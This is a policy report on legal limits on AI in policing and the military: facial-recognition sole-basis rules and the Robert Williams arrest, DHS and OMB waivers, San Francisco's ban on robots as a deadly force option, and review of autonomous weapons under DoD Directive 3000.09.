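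In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the proposals but asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. On 17 November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Until Parliament passes it, a chief constable can decline to use the technology. Merseyside Police have held back because of concerns about some 300,000 custody photographs. Members of the public, however, can only avoid the area or challenge the police afterwards.

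## Limiting arrests and civil penalties based on AI output in the United States

The usual American rule on police AI applies after the software has produced a result, later than the EU's judicial authorisation. An agency may use AI output, but not as the only ground for an arrest, a penalty or a refusal of benefits. This *sole-basis rule* resembles the EU's ban on decisions based solely on automated processing, but compliance depends on the evidence rather than the decision-maker. An officer can comply by glancing at a face match and one other document, but not by studying the match alone for an hour.

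### How little extra evidence is enough

Suppose software compares a still from a shop's security camera with millions of driving licence photos and suggests one man. If one such lead in five is right, the odds that he is the thief are 1 to 4. A detective then shows his photo, among others, to a guard who has watched the same video. The guard would pick out the real thief 90% of the time. But the software selects people who look like the thief, so the guard would also pick out a wrongly matched stranger 60% of the time. Extra evidence changes the odds as follows:

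new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if he is the thief ÷ chance of it if he is not).

The guard's choice raises the odds to ¼ × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The man is still probably innocent, but the police now have a match and an identification, so they can arrest him without breaking a sole-basis rule.

Phone records that place him near the shop would be far stronger evidence. If such records would place 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent people near the shop, the odds that he is the thief rise to 22.5 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Good corroboration would probably have come out differently if the software had been wrong.

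### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested a man on much the same evidence as the guard's. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the civil liberties group that represented him, describes what happened:

1. In 2018 a shoplifter allegedly stole several watches from a Shinola store. Detroit police took a blurry still from the store's video and had the Michigan State Police run a facial recognition search.
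2. The search returned an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match.
3. Police put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor. The contractor had not been in the store that day and knew of the theft only from the same video.
4. A detective applied for an arrest warrant but left out information that would have warned the magistrate that neither the match nor the lineup was reliable.
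5. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

The magistrate had the authority to refuse the warrant but not the information needed to see why he or she should.

Williams sued in April 2021. The city settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The police had already begun to change their rules. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department says that only general policies applied when officers arrested Williams, and that it later wrote a specific policy that requires three independent sign-offs.

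### What Detroit police must now do

The settlement, part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), governs each step from the search to the arrest.

- **Search.** Detectives may request a search only with a still image, and only to investigate robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
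- **Lead.** A second examiner and a supervisor must corroborate any match, and all three must sign.
- **Lineup.** Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must ensure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who presents the photos must not know which one shows the suspect.
- **Arrest.** A match plus a lineup identification is not enough. Police need additional independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data.
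- **Approval.** Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. The form has boxes for "approved" and "denied", with space for a name, a signature and a date.
- **Warrant.** The request must include a report that describes any defects in the image and warns that the match is not a positive identification.

The crime limit alone would have protected Williams, because detectives may not run a search for a shoplifter. The two commanding officers hold a veto, and the form lets others find out later who declined to use it.

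If the city breaks the agreement, Williams can ask the federal court to enforce it. The court can do so until 28 June 2028, and the city may not propose changes that weaken the new protections before then. Other people whom Detroit police wrongly arrest are not parties to the agreement, so they would probably have to bring their own lawsuits. After 2028 the police department can ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules.

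The settlement also gave the department 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and required it to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the settlement's rules the best in the nation for police departments that insist on using facial recognition. The ACLU has an interest in praising rules its lawyers negotiated, but they are much stricter than a rule that only bars arrests based solely on a match.

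### Courts and states

Elsewhere, people whom police wrongly arrest may have to rely on the constitutional requirement of probable cause. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

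The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone, as Osorio alleges. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not stop the arrest, but the lawsuit may give it some force. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough.

Some states have similar rules in statute. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal effects, by trained people who have the authority to change them, but it sets no minimum time for review.

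Since January 2026, California officers who use AI to write any part of a police report must disclose this and sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Departments must also keep the first AI draft, which defence lawyers can use to check what the officer changed. These reports matter for rules against basing a decision solely on AI output, because a signed report counts as the officer's own account even if software wrote it.

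### The Homeland Security directive and its waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has a sole-basis rule in its Directive 139-08. The department issued the first version five days before President Biden left office, and a revised version took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, compares the two versions, and FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* also covers the change to the privacy officer's role.

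| | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or benefit denials | Yes | Yes, but translation, transcription and other support functions do not count as sole reliance |
| Mandatory human oversight | For AI that affects safety or rights, and AI used for significant or final decisions | For "high-impact" AI |
| Chief privacy officer's duty | Ensure that AI does not erode privacy protections | Ensure that AI complies with them |
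| Waiver | No such provision | The chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the bans |

To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must consult other officials and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override laws, regulations or government-wide policy, so an arrest would still need probable cause. But one official can lift the ban on using AI output as the sole basis for action in a particular use, without changing the ban's text.

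Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the AI officer can lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent AI officer could come up with a justification for lifting one.

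The department presents the directive as a way to advance innovation while managing risks. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's AI use is subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that ICE would check a new surveillance contract against the directive. Neither statement explains why the department needs the power to waive its own bans. If the concern is that a ban written for arrests might block something harmless or urgent, a list of exceptions or a waiver that expires after 30 days would also address it.

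### The government-wide memorandum

A DHS waiver cannot override memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. The memorandum uses a broader test than whether AI output is the sole basis for a decision. It classifies AI as *high-impact* if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

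The memorandum presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, facial recognition by law enforcement, detecting benefit fraud and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. The DHS directive treats such translation as a support function. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

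An agency's AI officer can waive these practices for a specific system, but the conditions are tighter than in the DHS directive. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

M-25-21's waiver conditions do not apply when DHS waives its sole-basis ban, because M-25-21 contains no such ban. If DHS waived the ban for a face-matching tool, the tool would still need human oversight under M-25-21, but the public might never learn of the waiver. The DHS directive covers national security systems and M-25-21 does not, so waiving the ban for those systems could remove more protection. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed when an agency ignores it cannot sue on that ground alone.

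An agency can avoid the safeguards without a waiver by deciding that a system's output is not a principal basis for decisions. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS did this for a database that immigration officers search with facial recognition to detect visa fraud. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that ICE's investigative branch gives similar reasons for some planned systems, arguing that their output only supports decisions and that staff review it before acting.

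The second reason is circular because it relies on human review to avoid the rules that would require the agency to make that review effective. The branch does have an outside check, however. Peter Hatch, one of its senior officials, points out that defence lawyers can demand the AI inputs and outputs behind a criminal case, so investigators have to verify each step. That check is strongest for cases that go to court.

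### How immigration agents treat a face match

ICE and Customs and Border Protection have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, since May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app searches government records for a match. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media that ICE calls the result a "definitive" determination of immigration status. An agent who arrests someone based only on that result would break the sole-basis rule unless DHS had waived it.

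tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that draws on The Guardian, adds that agents have sometimes disregarded documents that contradicted the app. In one raid the app gave two different wrong names for the same woman. DHS replies that the app uses a high matching threshold, searches only limited immigration databases and is lawful.

Officials also say the app reduces detentions of people who have legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. This is plausible, since a correct match can clear someone on the spot, but agents could get that benefit while still accepting a passport that contradicts the app.

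The reported errors are individual cases and do not show how often agents rely on a match alone. By early 2026, agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If one use in 1,000 gave a wrong identity, there would have been more than 100 errors.

A February 2026 ruling in Oregon suggests that courts can more easily enforce a rule if it requires officers to make a specific finding. Federal law allows immigration officers to arrest someone without a warrant only if the person is likely to escape before the officers can get one. ICE officers had used Elite, an app that maps people with any past contact with the immigration system, including naturalised citizens. One officer testified that its leads were generally "not accurate".

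In one case, officers followed a van without confirming who was driving, because its registered owner was on a target list. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the judge issued a preliminary injunction because ICE had probably made arrests without assessing the risk of escape. He did not have to decide how much the officers had relied on software.

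ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, as Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. Detroit prohibits its officers from using mobile facial recognition or using facial recognition to check immigration status. Departments without such rules would have to decide what officers may do after a match.

### Choosing the wording

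The drafter of a rule on AI evidence has three main options, which would have had different effects on Williams.

| Rule | Would it have prevented his arrest? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI output may not be the sole basis | Probably not | The detective also had the lineup |
| AI output may not be a principal basis | Probably | Only the match had led police to Williams, though the detective could have called the lineup the main evidence |
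| Independent evidence must link the person to the offence | Yes, if somebody enforced it | The contractor had seen only the same video |

The second option uses OMB's test to ban decisions for which AI output is a principal basis. M-25-21 itself only requires safeguards for such decisions, so the police could still have arrested Williams after testing the software and training the detective.

The third rule is best for arrests, if the drafter defines "independent". A suitable clause might read: "An officer may not arrest a person or request a warrant on the basis of AI output unless independent evidence links that person to the offence. Evidence is not independent if it comes from the data the software analysed, or from a witness who knows the events only from those data. The officer must list the independent evidence in writing and sign the list." For a civil penalty, the clause would require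 evidence beyond the software's flag and the records behind it, such as an employer's confirmation or the person's own reply.

The main drawback is that some guilty people will escape arrest because a video is the only evidence against them. Detectives could still use a match to decide where to look for more evidence. In Williams's case, they would have had to look for evidence that he was in the store, and he was nowhere near it.

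## Regulating armed police robots in cities

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers. Police then killed him with plastic explosives strapped to a robot, the first time an American police robot had killed a suspect, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No rule specific to robots applied, only the general limits on deadly force. Under the Fourth Amendment, police may use such force against someone who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury.

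A rule requiring human decisions would not have prevented the killing in Dallas, because people controlled the robot remotely and made every decision. A city that wants to prevent such killings has to ban armed police robots.

### California's approval procedure

Since January 2022 a California law known as AB 481 has required police departments and sheriffs to get approval from elected officials for "military equipment". The term covers remotely piloted vehicles on the ground or in the air, and weaponised vehicles of any kind. AB 481 does not ban any of this equipment. The State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections after it set out a procedure:

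1. **Policy.** The police write a policy that lists each type of equipment, its authorised uses, its cost, the training it requires and the penalties for misuse.
2. **Publication.** They post the proposed policy online at least 30 days before any public hearing.
3. **Hearing.** The governing body, usually a city council or county board, considers the policy at an open meeting and hears public comment.
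4. **Vote.** The governing body can approve the policy, by ordinance, only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy will protect civil rights, that any purchase is cost-effective, and that past use followed the rules or the police have corrected the breaches.
5. **Annual report.** The police report every year on how they used the equipment, and on complaints, violations and costs. They hold a public meeting within 30 days.
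6. **Renewal.** The governing body reviews the ordinance at least once a year and votes on whether to renew it. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, it must refuse renewal or require changes to the policy.

When the law was new, police had to stop using existing equipment if elected officials did not approve a policy for it within 180 days. The law specifies no such consequence if a governing body later skips its annual vote. Under San Francisco's policy, the supervisors "may" vote on renewal if they think it necessary, although state law requires the vote.

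State agencies have more freedom. According to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024), they must write and publish a policy, but they don't need outside approval and don't have to file an annual report.

### The San Francisco votes

San Francisco's police owned 17 robots in 2022, mostly for bomb disposal and looking into dangerous places. Their draft policy did not address whether a robot could use force. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the Rules Committee, added a ban: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later, the police replaced it with a rule that allowed deadly force by robot when there was an imminent risk to life that outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD".

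Peskin accepted this because the police had persuaded him that deadly force might sometimes be the only option. The committee approved the policy unanimously, and the full board considered it at three meetings between 29 November and 13 December.

| Date in 2022 | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Require officers to try or evaluate alternatives first | Passed 9–2 |
| 29 November | Let only three senior police officials authorise deadly force by robot | Passed 11–0 |
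| 29 November | Approve the whole policy, with these limits | Passed 8–3 |
| 6 December | Delete the limits | Passed 6–5, then rescinded 11–0 |
| 6 December | Delete the limits and ban robots as a deadly force option | Passed 8–3 |
| 6 December | Approve the whole policy, with the ban | Passed 11–0 |
| 6 December | Send a separate file on robots to the Rules Committee | Passed 11–0 |
| 13 December | Give the policy, with the ban, final approval | Passed 10–1 |

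The November results come from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022), the 6 December results from its *Meeting Minutes* (2022), and the final vote from *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022).

After the vote of 29 November, the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) ruled out robots with guns, but described a robot that could carry an explosive charge into a building to "incapacitate or disorient" an armed person. The police chief, William Scott, called this a last resort in cases of mass violence.

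A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes, and opponents campaigned in the week between them. 48 Hills' *Public outrage works* reports that 44 community and civil rights groups demanded a change. A press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, reports that more than 100 people protested at City Hall and that there were questions about whether the November vote had met state transparency requirements. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that Supervisor Gordon Mar switched sides because he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities.

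The 6–5 vote on 6 December deleted the limits that the board had added in November but, as worded, left the police department's own sentence in the policy. Because of this drafting error, robots could have used deadly force on looser terms than before. The supervisors unanimously rescinded the vote and passed a motion that banned robots from using deadly force.

The minutes show that supervisors voted 8 to 3 for the ban that day. Five of the eight in favour had changed their minds since November. All eleven then voted for the policy that contained the ban, perhaps because rejecting it would also have held up approval of everything else on the list, from armoured vehicles to tear gas. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reports a unanimous vote to ban deadly robots, which matches only the second vote, while the ACLU of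 Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* gives the 8 to 3 count.

### What San Francisco's ban covers now

The ban took effect on 22 January 2023, and sending the robot question back to committee has not changed it. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted on its website in 2026, still contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." According to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, and used its other robots only in training. The department has no weaponised vehicles.

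Peskin's draft banned all force by robot, but the final text bans only "deadly" force. In their 2022 statement, the police classed the explosive charge as an "intermediate" force option unless it caused serious injury or death. They could therefore argue that the ban still permits a charge meant to stun a gunman, even if it might kill him.

The ban also appears in the section on ground robots, and drones have a separate policy. Another clause appears to let outside police forces bring equipment not on San Francisco's list if an emergency requires their help, so a neighbouring force could perhaps supply an armed robot in a siege like the one in Dallas.

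An officer who breaks the policy faces an internal investigation. The police chief can suspend the officer for up to ten days, and a heavier penalty must go to the Police Commission. Under the ordinance, the city does not owe damages to anyone injured by a breach of it, so the family of someone killed by a robot would have to rely on other law, such as the Fourth Amendment.

Drones are now the more important case. Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) reports that about 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments were flying them by late 2024, and that San Francisco's police accepted a $9.4 million donation in June 2025 to expand their programme. They had 98 drones when it was published and had deployed them about 1,122 times between January and August.

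The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns against police militarisation, alleges in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* that the police acquired six drones without the public process AB 481 requires. The city's supervisors later approved a drone policy.

City law also pushes the police to use more drones. A February 2026 draft of the San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026) quotes a mandate to use them "to the maximum extent possible", subject to the city's policies on privacy and civil liberties. The June draft would bar the police from using drones "as a force option". This ban would be broader than the one on ground robots because it would also cover pepper spray and stun devices. But it is an internal police order, which the Police Commission can change without a vote by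 the supervisors.

### Other cities and states

Oakland's police had a device that fires a blank shotgun shell to disable bombs with a jet of water. They acknowledged that in an emergency they could load it with live rounds and mount it on a robot. In October 2022, after public opposition, they dropped a proposal to allow this, and the Associated Press reports that they opted for pepper spray instead. Mission Local reports that they hoped to return to the idea later.

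Other California cities may have left the question open without debating it. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee told Mission Local that, as she understood it, most police policies did not mention robots, so only general restrictions on force applied. The wording of AB 481 supports a stricter reading, because police need approval to use equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". This suggests that a policy that does not mention armed robots does not permit them, though a council can remove the doubt by banning them explicitly.

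When New York City's police began flying drones in 2018, their own rules barred them from arming them. Some states restrict armed police drones by law. Virginia has barred police from deploying weaponised drones, except at certain federal and space facilities. North Dakota's 2015 law bars only lethal weapons. Its sponsor had proposed banning all weapons, but legislators narrowed the bill, so police could still arm drones with devices such as stun guns and tear gas.

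### Who decides when the robot steers itself

These rules all concern robots that police officers usually steer. A ban on arming the robots still applies if software takes over the steering. Where there is no ban, or the ban covers only lethal weapons, the rules don't specify whether an officer or the software decides when to use force.

AB 481 refers to "remotely piloted" vehicles, so police could argue that an unarmed drone that flies itself does not need approval. An armed one would need approval as a weaponised vehicle. Definitions of drones are already changing. The San Francisco Police Department's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit (TSU)* includes "preprogrammed" aircraft, and the June 2026 draft includes those "controlled remotely or autonomously".

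The same draft would treat a drone as "an extension of the member during police actions". This would make an officer responsible for what the drone does, but would not require the officer to have decided it. Britain's rule on benefit decisions made by computers works in much the same way.

In November 2022 San Francisco adopted a rule requiring one of three senior officials to authorise deadly force by a police robot, then deleted it a week later. Campaigners from the American Friends Service Committee, writing on the ACLU's website, called such authorisation a "perfunctory check" because it leaves the decision with the police. The check would be weaker still with a self-piloting robot, because the chief could authorise the mission and the software could choose whom to use force against and when.

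A drafter who wants to cover both the weapon and the decision could write two clauses:

- **Weapon ban.** "The police may not use an uncrewed vehicle to apply force to a person, whatever it carries and whether a person or software controls it."
- **Human decision.** "An uncrewed vehicle may not follow, stop or apply force to a person unless an officer watching the scene has approved that action against that person. The vehicle must break off if the officer cancels the action or loses contact with it."

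Suppose a drone pilots itself to a report of a man with a knife.

| What the drone does | Weapon ban | Human-decision clause |
|---|---|---|
| Films the street until officers arrive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follows the man home without asking anyone | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Follows him with an officer's approval, then loses its radio link | Allowed | Must break off |
| Flies into him to knock him down, without asking anyone | Forbidden, though it is unarmed | Forbidden |
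| Fires a stun device when its software classes him as a threat | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fires the device after an officer watching the video approves | Forbidden | Allowed |

A drone that fires a stun device when its software classifies someone as a threat would be an autonomous weapon system under the US Defense Department's definition, because it selects and engages a target without further operator intervention. San Francisco's current rule on robots would not clearly forbid such a drone, even if the rule covered drones, because police usually class stun devices as less than lethal.

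The human-decision clause would have allowed the Dallas killing, since officers chose the target and controlled the robot. The protection it offers also depends on how well an officer can judge the scene from a screen. Tu argues that hurting someone through a video screen is very different from hurting someone in front of you. An officer who supervises ten drones may also approve a request at a glance. The clause could limit each officer to one drone whenever force might be used.

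The weapon ban avoids these problems but removes the option that Scott wanted for a mass shooting. San Francisco's police had never used a robot to attack anyone before 2022, so the city has probably lost little from the ban, though the police were thinking of events too rare to show up in a few years of reports. The campaigners claim that supervisors' questioning of the police showed that an armed robot would not have been safe or effective in the police's main example, the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas.

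A council should adopt the ban separately from the rule on who authorises deadly force, because support for a ban may collapse after a massacre and the rule should remain if the ban is repealed. San Francisco's supervisors instead deleted the requirement for a senior official's approval when they added the ban. If a later board simply removed the ban, the robot policy would not specify who has to authorise deadly force.

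## Reviewing autonomous weapons under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

Unlike San Francisco's police, the US armed forces may use robots to kill. US policy does not require a human in the loop to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. It also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

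Official statements encourage the mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may be accurate about the weapons then in use, but the directive does not require the department to keep it that way.

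Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

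The directive covers only weapons, and it excludes mines and cyber operations. It therefore probably does not cover a separate program that only gives an officer a list of targets, even if the officer approves each target within seconds, as journalists have reported happening in recent wars.

### Who selects the target

The 2023 text classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though it may find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This category includes weapons that an operator can monitor and stop, an arrangement known as having a "human on the loop".

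A specific group is, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who orders a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has chosen only a type of target, so the weapon is autonomous.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover:

- supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
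- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

All three apply only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no autonomous mode.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks each vehicle on a screen | Operator | No, it is semi-autonomous |
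| The same drone, with a mode for picking targets itself when it loses contact | Operator, or the drone in that mode | Yes |
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model | Drone | Yes |
| Drone that finds enemy radars and jams them | Drone | No, exempt |
| Crewed ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator watches | Gun | No, exempt |
| The same gun, set to fire at people by itself | Gun | Yes |

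The working group gives advice when the service developing a weapon asks, but the directive does not require the group to confirm that the weapon is exempt from senior review. Someone must document the exemption, though a service that wants to avoid the review has a reason to interpret the exemptions broadly.

### A ship's defensive gun

A gun on a crewed warship might track incoming missiles by radar and fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrived together, an operator who had to approve every shot would have two seconds for each.

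A ship's gun that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It is exempt from senior review as long as an operator supervises it and can stop it, and the crew uses it only to defend the ship against equipment used in a time-critical or saturation attack. It must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, which the directive requires for every weapon it covers.

The exemption depends on how the navy intends to use the gun. The navy would need senior approval to let it fire by itself at people on a pier. The directive is less clear about a crewed speedboat, because it uses the department's dictionary definition of materiel and does not address equipment with people inside.

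The 2012 exemption from senior review for defensive weapons covered only those protecting staffed bases and crewed platforms. Since 2023 it has also covered weapons defending deployed ships with nobody aboard. An operator must still supervise these weapons, but would do so from a distance and could not stop them if the radio link failed.

### A drone that searches for targets

Suppose an army unit wants a drone that attacks mobile air-defence radars. The unit chooses an area and a time limit, and the drone dives on the first vehicle that matches its target type. The drone is autonomous because nobody has selected a particular vehicle, and no exemption applies because it is used to attack rather than defend.

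The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first review the weapon before formal development, which begins after the preliminary design. In the second review, before the weapon can be used in operations, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

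| What they check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Tests, procedures and training have shown that operators can exercise it |
| Time and area | The drone will stay within the commander's limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate check, but the tests must cover this |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures |
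| Correcting faults | The design reduces failures and their consequences | Engineers can reprogram the drone quickly, and somebody monitors it for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Each of these officials can veto the drone as a type of weapon, but none has to review individual strikes. Once they approve it, the last human decision before an attack is the commander's choice of area, time and type of target.

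The time limit a commander sets can matter a great deal. Suppose 40 civilian trucks cross the area every hour and the software mistakes one in 500 for a radar. If the drone meets no real radar first, the chance that it attacks a truck is about 4% in half an hour and 15% in two hours. A commander who sets the shorter limit has exercised judgment about the risk, though not about any particular truck. The reviewers decide whether this is "appropriate".

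A unit needs new approvals for its drone if a change, such as targeting different vehicles or flying over a city instead of a desert, is substantial enough to fall outside the first approval. A broadly worded first approval covers more changes, so reviewers will reexamine the drone less often.

A version of the weapon that sends video to an operator, who picks each vehicle to attack, would avoid both senior reviews. This exemption gives designers a reason to keep a person in the loop, but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision. The weapon would still be exempt if the operator accepted every vehicle the software highlighted.

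### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in them. A weapon covered by a waiver must still be designed to allow human judgment, but no senior official has to check that it is.

The waiver in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was narrower than the one in the 2023 version. The three officials who then reviewed these weapons were to request it, apparently together, and it could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, although a separate paragraph requires the services to conduct legal reviews. Neither version gives the waiver an expiry date or requires the deputy secretary to tell Congress about it. The Office of Management and Budget's waiver for civilian AI, by contrast, lapses unless an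 official renews it every year.

The 2012 version also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not pick new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. A drone designed to pick targets after losing contact still needs senior approval because it has an autonomous mode, but only the general duty to reduce failures covers a drone that does so because of a fault.

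### The White House orders a revision

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over whether Anthropic could bar its models from fully autonomous weapons. If a supplier's terms forbid such use, they can in effect require a human decision, but they bind the government only while it needs that supplier.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum names no company, but a supplier that reserves a right to refuse certain military uses could fall under both provisions. Agencies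 can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days, which is more paperwork than they need to skip the review of an autonomous weapon.

The memorandum also gave the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop. The memorandum does not require the department to keep or delete the phrase about human judgment.

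The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a revision. Anyone reviewing a weapon should check for the version in force on the department's Directives Division website, which published the 2023 text. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a limited update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

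Bloomberg News reports that in April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets but did not make it public. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and that reliance on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it supplies none. Its chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon, and a searching drone would still need approval under the 2023 directive. But the doctrine treats keeping a human in the loop as a practice that the armed forces may abandon.

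### What Congress may put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Defense Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive only requires that weapons be designed to allow such judgment, so the committee's wording would also govern how people use them.

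The committee's draft also explains the phrase in more detail. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

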